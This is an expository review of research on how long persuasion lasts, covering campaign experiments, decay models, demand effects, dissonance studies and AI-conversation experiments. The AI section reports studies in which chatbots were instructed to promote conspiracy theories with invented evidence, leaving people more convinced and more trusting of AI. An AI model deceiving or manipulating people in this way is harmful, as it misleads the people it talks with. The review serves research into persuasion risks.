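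That may happen less outside the laboratory. When another researcher spread the positions over several weeks, people's ratings mostly followed the latest one. Repeating a message also seems to slow the loss for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a study of 2,588 people who read either one or three messages about climate change. Reading three messages did not persuade people more, but a week later they retained 83 percent of the effect, compared with 32 percent for those who read one. After eight weeks the advantage was gone, and only 6 to 8 percent of people were still persuaded.

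A message can also have an effect without giving people new information, by making something they already know come to mind more easily, which psychologists call priming. Perry's advert reminded Texans that they liked Texas, and Gerber and colleagues think priming explains its short-lived effect better than online processing does. Hill and colleagues cite an even clearer case. When a local college football team won on the weekend before an election, the party in office gained about one percentage point, but earlier wins made no difference. Voters learned nothing about the government from the football, so forgetting an argument can't explain why the effect faded.

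Priming could also explain why the effect of the opinion pieces fell quickly and then levelled off. Coppock and colleagues suggest that the immediate effect combined priming, which faded within ten days, with information, which lasted. This is plausible, but they did not measure the two separately.

People also hear contrary messages after the persuader has gone. Kalla and Broockman think this is one reason early campaigning loses its effect, since the media and the other side eventually bring up everything the first message left out. The Miami experiment is the best evidence here that an effect can survive a contrary message. But participants saw only one opposing advert and answered immediately afterwards, whereas a real campaign would repeat the attack for weeks.

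News coverage can also shrink a measured effect by informing the control group, since the effect is the difference between the two groups. Suppose a canvasser tells someone in August that a candidate wants to cut pensions, and everyone else learns this from the news in October. The first person may still believe it and still oppose the candidate, but the difference between the groups has disappeared. Kalla and Broockman's argument that voters absorb most of the relevant information by election day implies that some of this happens. The contact was wasted for the campaign either way, but the lost difference does not show that the person's belief faded.

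Another possible cause is that people return to the view of their group. In a general election the ballot shows each candidate's party, and in 2000 more than four in five people who identified with a party voted for its candidate. A Republican won over by a canvasser in July may therefore return to the Republican candidate by November. This would explain why Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points on ballot measures, where people vote on a proposal without party labels, and almost none in general elections. The comparison is imperfect because voters also tend to know less about ballot measures, which leaves more room for new information. Kalla and Broockman also tested whether contact pushed voters back towards their own party, and found no consistent effect.

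### Was some of it never belief?

Part of an immediate effect may disappear because it was never a change of mind. The psychologists Thomas Cook and Brian Flay suggested in 1978 that much of what experimenters had called attitude change might be only "elastic shifts" in people's answers, which reversed once they left the situation. Coppock, in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, describes one version of this idea, in which a demand effect fades because, weeks later, participants no longer feel pressure to please researchers.

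If participants change their answers to please researchers, they should change them more when they know what the researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five earlier experiments online with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers hoped to find. Telling them did not change the experiments' effects. Even paying participants to give the expected answers did not reliably shift their answers in that direction.

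The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) reports a less reassuring explanation from the political scientist Gaurav Sood: participants in online surveys may not be paying attention, and someone who skims past the hint can't act on it. Participants in chatbot studies have to read and answer the chatbot, so they are more likely to notice what it is arguing for. They may also be polite to the chatbot itself, which Mummolo and Peterson's experiments were not designed to detect.

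Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding the connection between the message and the survey, as Broockman and Kalla did. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence from economics, concludes that good design is normally enough. A follow-up survey also helps, though people may remember and repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would make an effect look more durable than it is. Coppock and colleagues added a distraction to half of their ten-day surveys partly to guard against this.

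Demand effects are probably not the main reason persuasion fades. The interviewers in Texas never mentioned Perry's adverts, so voters had no obvious way to guess what anyone wanted from them, but the adverts' effect still vanished within a week.

### Does careful thought make a change last?

The best-known theory of what makes persuasion last is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about a message's arguments and relating them to what one already knows. People who are motivated and able to do this change their minds if the arguments seem good. Others rely on cues such as the number of arguments or how credible the speaker seems. The model predicts that a change lasts longer when it comes from careful thought, because the person has connected the new attitude to other things in memory and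 is more likely to think of it again.

Laboratory studies mostly agree with this prediction, but there are fewer of them than you might expect for such a well-known theory. Hill and colleagues note that a 1995 review by Petty and two co-authors covered only a few studies, some with validity problems. Outside campaigns, they cite an internet experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman on attitudes to urban growth. Strong arguments changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later, except among the few participants who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy thinking. This fits the model, but Chong and Druckman did not assign those participants to think harder, and people who enjoy thinking may differ from others in many ways.

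The Miami canvassers used techniques that earlier experiments had linked to effortful thought, such as asking voters to explain their views and telling them they might soon have to vote on the issue. Broockman and Kalla say they don't know whether this is why the effect lasted. They changed everything about the conversation at once, including the subject, so any part of it could be responsible.

Careful thought can also work against the persuader, because someone who thinks hard about an argument may find its flaws. In Hill and colleagues' presidential data, the least educated voters moved most but went back quickly, moderately educated voters moved less but for longer, and the most educated barely moved. The professionals in the opinion-piece study also changed their views less than the general sample. The model therefore seems right that persuasion lasts longer when people think more, but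 persuaders may have to choose between a large change in people who are hardly thinking and a smaller, longer one in people who are.

### Influence that grows later

Sometimes people are more persuaded weeks after a message than they were at the time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It can happen when a message comes with a reason to discount it, such as news that its source is unreliable. If people forget the reason sooner than the arguments, their agreement rises. A simple model subtracts one fading effect from another:

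$$\Delta_t = A e^{-\lambda_A t} - D e^{-\lambda_D t}$$

$A$ is the initial effect of the arguments, and $D$ is the initial effect of the reason to discount them. Suppose the arguments are worth 10 points with a half-life of 30 days, and the discount is worth 8 points with a half-life of 5 days. The message's net effect is 2 points at first and rises to about 6 points after two weeks as the discount fades. The effect then shrinks as people forget the arguments, falling to 2.5 points after two months.

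Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments and found that the effect occurs only when both the arguments and the reason to discount them have a strong initial impact. The increase in persuasion over time was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason to discount it after hearing the arguments. Most persuasion does not meet these conditions, so the sleeper effect is an exception to the usual pattern of fading. Anyone who measures a message's effect only on the day people see it would probably discard a message with a 2-point effect first, and so miss any later increase.

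## How long do changes of mind produced by AI last?

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation with an AI disappears within months, but a small part can last for most of a year. The longest follow-up comes from experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders, including championship debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, about ten months after most of the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the third, they invited all participants to rate the same policy proposals again.

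### Five to ten months after the conversation

These are the effects among people who came back, compared with the control group:

| | Straight after the conversation | At follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.4 |

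The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real, since its interval excludes zero. The humans' effect may have vanished altogether.

On these figures, the AI retained 14 percent of its effect and the humans 5 percent, but both are rough estimates. Based on the ends of the intervals, the AI's share could be anywhere from 3 to 26 percent, and the humans' share could also be as high as 26 percent. If both had retained 14 percent, the AI would still lead by about 0.8 points after ten months, which is within the interval for its lead. So the AI may be ahead then only because its initial effect was so much larger.

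About 69 percent of the original participants returned. People who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't, but participants who had talked to an AI were no more or less likely to return than those who had talked to a human. The AI's lead over humans also held when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the sample and made pessimistic assumptions about the people who didn't return. These checks support that lead more directly than they support the AI's 1.9-point effect compared with the control group. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

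Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by careless answers or a wish to please researchers. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that faded, some of which could still have come from politeness.

They also expected that the AI's effect might fade faster than the humans'. In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. People talking to the AI may therefore have had less chance to look for flaws in its arguments, and the elaboration likelihood model would predict a less durable change in that case. The follow-up showed no sign that the AI's effect faded faster.

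The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker for donations. In the donation experiment, the AI had persuaded people to give much more of their £1 bonuses to Save the Children than canvassers had. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and let them choose again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second choice. The difference between them was 1.4 percentage points of the bonus, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

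People may have kept a better opinion of the charity without giving more, perhaps because they felt they had already done their share. But a fundraiser who wanted a second donation would apparently have had to persuade them again.

### One month after the conversation

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, more than half of the persuasive effect was gone after a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss political issues with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and contacted them again a month later. The effect of a first chat fell from 8.8 to 3.2 points (36 percent retained), and that of a second chat, on another issue, fell from 9.0 to 3.8 points (42 percent retained).

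Some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of talking to it. The message moved them by 6.1 points at first, and about half of that effect, 3.0 points, remained a month later. Conversation initially moved participants almost three points more than the message did, but after a month its effect was nearly the same, at 3.2 points. The intervals are wide enough that conversation may still have had a modestly larger effect, but the narrowing of the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

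This is a real example of the problem with choosing a method by its immediate score. Conversations averaging nine minutes looked clearly better than a short text on the day, but someone who cared only about opinions a month later would have had little reason to prefer them.

AI persuasion also doesn't look unusually durable compared with older kinds. The newspaper opinion pieces in the previous section kept about half their effect after thirty days, a share similar to that of the AI's written message and slightly higher than that of its conversations.

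Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change, because most voters already hold them firmly. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, 2025). Afterwards the two groups differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The researchers contacted the participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the effect remained.

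They reached that figure by asking how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one. If $Y_0$, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are someone's ratings before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up, the model is

$$Y_2 - Y_0 = b_0 + b_1(Y_1 - Y_0) + b_2Y_0$$

and $b_1$ is meant to be the share of the change that lasts. It came out at 0.34, or 0.25 if the 16 percent of people who did not return had gone back entirely to their old views. The advantage of this method is that it needs fewer people than comparing the two groups again.

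The model's weakness is that noisy ratings can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose someone's real preference is 50, but they carelessly enter 40 before the chat, then 50 right after it and again a month later. The model counts this as a 10-point change that lasted completely, even though the chatbot did nothing. With enough such people, $b_1$ would be above zero even if no persuasion had lasted.

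A direct comparison of the two groups avoids this problem. It suggests that 26 percent of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. The groups' stated chances of voting for Harris still differed by about 3 points, almost as much as at first, while their chances of voting for Trump no longer differed. This mixed result is probably due more to noise than to anything about the candidates. A referee also pointed out that Lin and colleagues had not measured real behaviour, such as voting or donating.

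### Corrected beliefs and planted beliefs

The DebunkBot study of 2024 found much more durable change. Its chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later. The chatbot first asked people why they believed the theory and then answered those reasons with evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which the effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without offering counter-evidence.

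An AI can also make up evidence for a false theory. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and told the AI to argue either for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had very similar effects. People also liked the AI better when it promoted the theory, and came away trusting AI more.

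A later version of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), finds that several newer models could also move average belief substantially in either direction, although arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

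When the researchers later corrected what the AI had told people, the induced belief went away. That is reassuring, but the researchers knew exactly which claims to correct. Someone a chatbot misleads at home may never hear those claims corrected, and we can't tell from the experiment how long the belief would last without a correction.

### Small studies over two to four weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found no fading of the changes after two weeks. They recruited 53 people, mostly young adults, through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral the acts in various scenarios were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promoted a relative who did poor work. Each person discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that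 kept to non-moral topics.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of the 47 people who returned, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time, but the change after the first day could easily be due to chance.

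A bigger problem is that the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The control scenarios started nearer the middle on average, so they would show less of this drift. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing.

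They also suggest that AI influence may last longer than human influence, because earlier research found that people stopped conforming to others' judgements after about three days. Their experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't test this. The moral change also didn't spread reliably to a closely related question. People's views on how severely to punish the same acts shifted slightly on the day of the experiment, but the overall shift had disappeared two weeks later.

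*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports another effect that did not fade. Intellectual humility is a readiness to accept that one's views may be wrong. Among 400 people, those who had a reflective dialogue with an AI gained 0.187 points more than a comparison group, and the difference was again 0.187 points after 14 days. The match is partly luck, since the interval around the change runs to about 0.09 points in either direction. Participants could have lost about half of the gain without the researchers detecting it.

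Rani and colleagues asked whether people whom an AI corrects get better at spotting false news themselves. Their 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The researchers had tested the AI beforehand and removed the items it got wrong, so it nearly always steered people towards the right answer.

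With the AI's help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points, and people who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 percent of conversations. But people didn't become more accurate on their own. Their unaided accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, though this difference could be due to chance. On new items shown after the conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

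Rani and colleagues suggest that relying on AI may weaken people's own judgement. But every participant used the AI, so tiredness or boredom with the task could also explain the decline. The evidence that participants' judgement didn't improve is clearer than the evidence that it declined.

The AI raised accuracy by 26 points in the third session, about as much as in the first (22 points). An AI that people consult regularly can therefore keep affecting their judgements without lastingly changing how they think, much like the political adviser described earlier. Researchers know less about how repeated conversations affect opinions. *Talk2AI* (2026) is meant to help with this by collecting weekly conversations in which people discussed one topic with the same AI model for four weeks.

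### One decay rate does not fit

The two large political experiments allow a rough calculation. After one month, people had kept about 39 percent of the AI's effect, averaging the two chats. If they kept 39 percent of what was left every month, the share remaining after ten months would be

$$0.39^{10} \approx 0.00008$$

or less than 0.01 percent. An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point. In fact 1.9 points remained, and even the bottom of the interval, 0.4 points, is hundreds of times larger than this prediction.

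The formula from the previous section with a part that fades and a part that stays does much better. If 14 percent stays, then

$$0.39 = 0.14 + 0.86e^{-\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the monthly rate at which the other 86 percent fades. This gives a rate of about 1.24, so the fading part halves roughly every 17 days.

That formula could hardly fail to fit, because it has two adjustable numbers and there are only two measurements. The power formula that Hill and colleagues tried on television adverts is also worth comparing. It has no permanent part, but the decline keeps getting slower. Setting all three formulas to match the one-month result, and the two-part formula to match the ten-month result as well, gives these shares remaining:

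| Formula | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 64% | 39% | 15% | 0.008% |
| 14 percent stays and the rest fades | 62% | 39% | 21% | 14% |
| Power, $(t+1)^{-0.274}$ with $t$ in days | 48% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

The power formula gives 21 percent, which is higher than the 14 percent Hackenburg and colleagues found but within the range of 3 to 26 percent consistent with their data. The small remaining effect could therefore be permanent or still fading very slowly.

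Differences between people could also produce the same curve. The published average of 1.9 points could mean either that almost everyone kept a tiny change, or that one person in ten kept a 19-point change while the other nine returned completely to their original views. A movement looking for committed recruits would much prefer the second outcome.

This analysis combines two experiments on British political issues that had different participants. Most of the AI models in the later experiment were also newer and had larger immediate effects. If those effects also last longer, the one-month figure is too low for the newer models. But to reach 14 percent after ten months at a constant rate, people would have to keep 82 percent of the remaining effect each month, about twice the share they kept with GPT-4o. That seems unlikely, but settling the question would require measuring the same people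 at several points.

### Why do some changes last longer?

Timing is probably part of the answer. The two-part formula predicts that 62 percent of an effect remains after two weeks, and the smaller studies are not precise enough to distinguish that reliably from 100 percent. The changes in moral judgement and intellectual humility may have faded later, as the political ones did.

Timing can't explain why DebunkBot's effect lasted. The formula predicts that about 21 percent of the effect would remain at two months, but the reduction in conspiracy belief was still intact. Facts alone don't guarantee that a change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues also told their AI to persuade with information, and most of its effect disappeared even though it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

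How long a change of mind lasts may depend more on the role of the facts than on their number. Someone who believes in a conspiracy because of one suspicious detail has little reason to return to that belief after learning that the detail has an innocent explanation. A policy usually has real advantages and disadvantages, so even a person who remembers every fact in its favour can later hear a good argument against it. People who give up a conspiracy theory will also find that most news sources agree with them, whereas people who are persuaded to support a policy will keep meeting its opponents.

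Personal relevance could also help changes last, since DebunkBot answered each person's own reasons. The election experiments count against this as a full explanation, because many of those conversations were about a policy the participant had chosen as important, yet most of the effect seems to have faded. People who could recall something from the conversation also didn't clearly keep more of their change than people who remembered nothing.

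Weakly held views are easier to change, but the strength of an opinion may have less effect on how much of the change lasts. The GPT-4o chats moved opinions on British policy by about 9 points and the election chats moved candidate preference by about 3, yet the estimated share of the change remaining after a month or so was roughly similar, at between a quarter and two-fifths. This comparison is loose because the experiments used different questions in different countries. Weak opinions are also unlikely to explain DebunkBot's results, because its participants already believed the theory it argued against.

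The best test would be to follow people an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory and people it had talked out of one. If only the corrections lasted, that would suggest that changes of mind last because the new belief is true or agrees with what people hear elsewhere. If the false beliefs lasted just as long, the format of the conversation would be a better explanation. But researchers can't ethically leave people believing a falsehood for months to see how long the belief lasts, so the persistence of false beliefs is likely to remain less well measured than that of corrections.

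## How closely are attitudes and actions connected?

A change of mind can last for months without leading to any action. Psychologists have studied the gap between attitudes and actions since the 1930s. They have found that attitudes predict what people do, but that changing an attitude or intention usually has a smaller effect on behaviour. They have also studied whether getting people to act makes them believe in what they did. The evidence for this is weaker than the idea's fame suggests.

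### Do people do what they say?

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, and he expected many hotels and restaurants to turn them away. Only one of 251 did. Six months later he wrote to all of them and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not.

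The comparison behind this apparently huge gap between attitude and action has serious flaws. Whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple, and nearly half of the businesses never replied. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had met two particular people travelling with a white academic. Refusing by post also avoids an awkward scene at the front desk. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread the study. LaPiere saw an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so for him the discrepancy was between people's real attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire. The same discrepancy could also affect most persuasion research, which relies on ratings.

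Unlike LaPiere's hoteliers, who behaved better than their answers suggested, the people in a civil rights-era study by Linn behaved worse. In the study, which Kruglanski and colleagues describe, Linn asked white women whether they would be willing to pose for a widely distributed photograph with a black man. Later they were asked to pose for one, apparently for a racial integration programme. The responses of 59 percent did not match what they had said before, and the mismatch was greatest among the women who had expressed the most positive attitudes.

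In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies like these and concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be weakly related or unrelated to behaviour than closely related to it. His review caused an uproar among scholars, according to *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017).

Later reviews found a closer connection. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If half of a group favoured something and half did it, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that 69 percent of those in favour did it, compared with 31 percent of the rest. Attitudes are therefore useful for predicting behaviour, but many people don't do what they favour.

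The correlation between attitudes and actions was higher for attitudes that people were sure of, had held steadily or had formed through direct experience. It was also higher when researchers asked people what they had done instead of observing them, so some of the correlation probably reflects people describing themselves consistently.

Much of the old pessimism about whether attitudes predict actions came from comparing general attitudes with specific acts. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) describe any act by its target, action, context and time. For example, someone might sign (action) a petition for a road charge (target) outside the library (context) on Saturday (time). Their review found strong relations between attitudes and acts only when the attitude measure matched the act on at least its target and action. Someone's opinion of the road charge matches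 only the target, so a researcher who wants to predict who will sign should ask how people feel about signing the petition.

Attitudes correlate more strongly with actions when the survey question is about the specific act, but this doesn't help a persuader much. The more closely the question matches the act, the more it resembles asking people whether they will do it. A chatbot that raises support for a policy by 13 points has changed a general attitude, which predicts any particular act less well than an attitude toward that act does.

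How well an attitude predicts behaviour also depends on the kind of attitude. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, cite a meta-analysis in which people's expectation that an act would be pleasant correlated with behaviour at 0.30, while their belief that it was beneficial correlated at 0.19. Facts about a policy mostly address whether it is beneficial, so a persuader who relies on them may produce a lot of agreement but less action.

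### What happens to behaviour when intentions change?

A correlation between attitudes and behaviour doesn't show that changing people's attitudes will change what they do, as Festinger pointed out in his 1963 address. People who like running tend to run, but some of them like it because they already run. Festinger suspected that an opinion changed by a single message would be unstable unless the person's surroundings or behaviour also changed to support it.

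Conner and Norman report that attitudes correlated with later behaviour at 0.30 across 426 tests. Allowing for past behaviour lowered that figure to 0.14, and lowered the figure for intentions from 0.42 to 0.22. Much of the apparent link between attitudes or intentions and later behaviour therefore reflects people carrying on as before.

Experiments give better evidence. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, changed the treated group's intentions, and then measured behaviour. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the typical treated person scored higher than about 75 percent of the comparison group on intention, but only about 64 percent on behaviour.

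Other meta-analyses that Conner and Norman review found a similar pattern:

| Experiments | What they changed | Size of that change ($d$) | Change in behaviour ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on various behaviours (Webb and Sheeran) | Intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 25 on exercise or healthy eating | Intentions | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 11 on exercise | Intentions | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 87 on various behaviours | Attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 |

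Most of these figures come from experiments chosen because they had changed attitudes or intentions. This favours experiments where chance made the change look larger, so the true change in intention was probably below 0.66, and the drop from intention to behaviour may be smaller than it appears.

Another comparison suggests that intentions affect behaviour less than the table implies. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that changed intentions by only 0.07 but changed behaviour by 0.20. The 47 successful experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more than these did, but behaviour by only 0.16 more. The two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, but part of the 0.36 change in behaviour in the successful experiments probably came from something other than intention, such as people's greater confidence that they could carry out the behaviour.

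Persuasion can still affect behaviour for months. Conner and Norman describe an experiment in which British students received messages about binge drinking a month before starting university. Over their first six months at university, these students reported drinking less and bingeing less often than students who got no messages. In another experiment, a booklet about indoor tanning made young women view it less favourably after a month, and they were tanning less often after six months. The change in attitude statistically accounted for the change in tanning. People had private reasons to change these health behaviours, so persuading them was much easier than persuading someone to take a risk for a stranger's cause.

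### Why don't people follow through?

Prestwich and colleagues (2015) explain in *Implementation intentions* that the gap comes mostly from people who intend to act and then don't. People seldom do things they had decided not to do. For a persuader, this means agreement is often necessary for a voluntary act but far from sufficient.

When people don't act on their attitudes, the most obvious reasons are cost and difficulty. Intentions predict behaviour less well as the goal gets harder, and people often underestimate how hard complicated tasks are. Opportunity also matters. Conner and Norman cite several studies in which intentions predicted health behaviour less well among poorer people, probably because they had less time and money to act on their intentions.

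Delay gives people time to change their minds. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those with less stable ones. In another analysis, stability fully explained why the link was strengthened by several other factors, including how certain people were and how much they expected to regret not acting. The fading described in the previous sections therefore widens the gap, since a persuasive effect that mostly disappears within a month will do little to produce an action that has to wait that long.

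Habit can override intention. *Habit and intention in everyday life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) found that past behaviour guides acts that people perform often and in the same setting, such as fastening a seat belt, while conscious intentions guide acts that are new, rare or performed in changing circumstances. This fits the experiments, where changes in attitude affected a frequent behaviour such as diet less than an occasional one such as cancer screening. An AI's request to do something unusual would not have to overcome an opposing habit unless the person's job had taught them one, such as always checking with a colleague before granting access.

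Other people's reactions matter too, as Linn's photograph study suggests. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, found that perceived social pressure and difficulty both weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour. When everyone expects you to do something, you may do it regardless of what you think. At average levels of pressure and difficulty, the correlation was 0.41.

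### If-then plans

One well-tested way to narrow the gap is to have people decide in advance when, where and how they will act. Psychologists call a plan of the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y" an implementation intention. Instead of resolving to support the road charge, a person might decide, "If I am at my desk after lunch on Tuesday, I will email my councillor."

Thinking about the situation in advance is supposed to make it easier to notice when it comes, and linking it to an action is supposed to mean that the person doesn't have to decide again at that moment. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. That is larger than the effect on behaviour in the experiments that only changed intentions, but the comparison is loose because the tests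 involved different goals, and the participants often already wanted to reach them.

An if-then plan may get a supporter of the road charge to write to a councillor, but it contains no argument, so it won't make an opponent want to write.

### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

Campaigners treat these as different jobs. Persuasion turns opponents or undecided people into supporters, and mobilization gets existing supporters to act. Suppose a share $s$ of the public supports a cause, a share $a$ of supporters acts on it, and nobody else does. The share of the public that acts is

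$$A = s \times a$$

If 40 percent of the public supports a cause and 5 percent of those supporters act, 2 percent of the public acts. Persuading another 10 percent of the public, an impressive result, would raise this to 2.5 percent. Getting 8 percent of the existing supporters to act instead of 5 percent would raise it to 3.2 percent without changing anyone's mind.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation probably overstates how much action persuasion produces. It assumes that new supporters act as often as old ones, but recent converts' views are likely to be less certain and less stable, and people act less on such views. Mobilization requires existing supporters, so when almost nobody favours a cause, its advocates have to persuade people first.

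Campaigners can't tell from attitude ratings whether a message will lead people to act. A message that moves many people from 30 to 45 out of 100 may produce no action, while a reminder to supporters may fill a town hall without changing anyone's rating.

### Does acting change what people believe?

If beliefs often fail to produce action, a persuader might start with the action instead. A person who has done something small for a cause may come to believe in it and then do more without further pressure. If this happened reliably, the difference between compliance and belief would matter much less, because compliance would turn into belief by itself.

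The classic evidence comes from Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. They had male Stanford students spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of the students either $1 or $20 (more than $200 today) to stand in for an absent assistant and tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. The next participant was really a young woman working for the researchers. Afterwards an interviewer, apparently from an unrelated survey, asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

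Students who had not told the lie rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Those paid $20 to lie rated them −0.05, which was not clearly different, while those paid $1 rated them +1.35. The smaller payment had apparently changed students' opinions more.

Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. "The tasks were boring" conflicts with "I said they were fun." A good reason for lying reduces the conflict. If $D$ is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the person said, and $C$ is the weight of those that justify it, then dissonance depends on

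$$\frac{D}{D+C}$$

A large payment increases $C$, so the ratio falls and the person has less need to change their opinion. With a small payment, the easiest way to reduce the dissonance is to decide that the tasks were quite enjoyable. The theory also fits Kelman's finding that students under less pressure to conform changed their attitudes more. Festinger and Carlsmith thought that result was inconclusive, because fewer students had conformed under low pressure and those who did may have been easier to persuade.

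Their own experiment had a milder version of the same problem. They excluded 11 students, which left only 20 in each group. Six of the 11 had refused the job, told the woman the truth or tried to get her number to explain. People who resist telling a lie may also resist changing their opinion to fit it.

Researchers later varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran a much larger test, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), which recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. Experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse and told others to begin. A control group freely wrote about other topics. Everyone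 then rated the fee increase from 1 to 9.

Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change among students who felt free to refuse, because they could not blame the experimenter. The reminder that they could refuse made them feel much freer, but it made no difference to their attitudes. They rated the increase at 2.60 on average, compared with 2.66 among students who had simply followed instructions and 2.14 in the control group.

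Writing the arguments therefore seems to have changed the students' ratings by about half a point, regardless of how free they felt. They were still strongly opposed to higher fees. They gave their ratings right after writing, so nobody knows whether the change lasted until the next day.

The half point may not come from dissonance either. Students who wrote for the fee increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the control group, but among students free to refuse, those who felt worst were less favourable to the increase. The students may have persuaded themselves simply by thinking of reasons. Festinger and Carlsmith cite earlier experiments in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who heard one or read one aloud.

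*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a commentary on the replication, defends the theory by reporting that students who wrote for the fee increase did change their attitudes if they said they had felt free. But students reported how free they had felt only after rating the fee increase, and someone who had come to support it might remember feeling freer. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no effect. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), replying to critics in *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude*, still have substantial concerns about the method's reliability. The replication did not vary payment, so it did not test the $1 and $20 result, but that result now has far less support than it seemed to have.

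### Does a small yes lead to a bigger one?

Another famous experiment measured later actions instead of attitudes. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, someone else asked them to have a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden. About 76 percent agreed, compared with 17 percent of people who were asked only to have the large sign. This is called the foot-in-the-door technique, after the salesman who is hard to send away once he has a foot inside.

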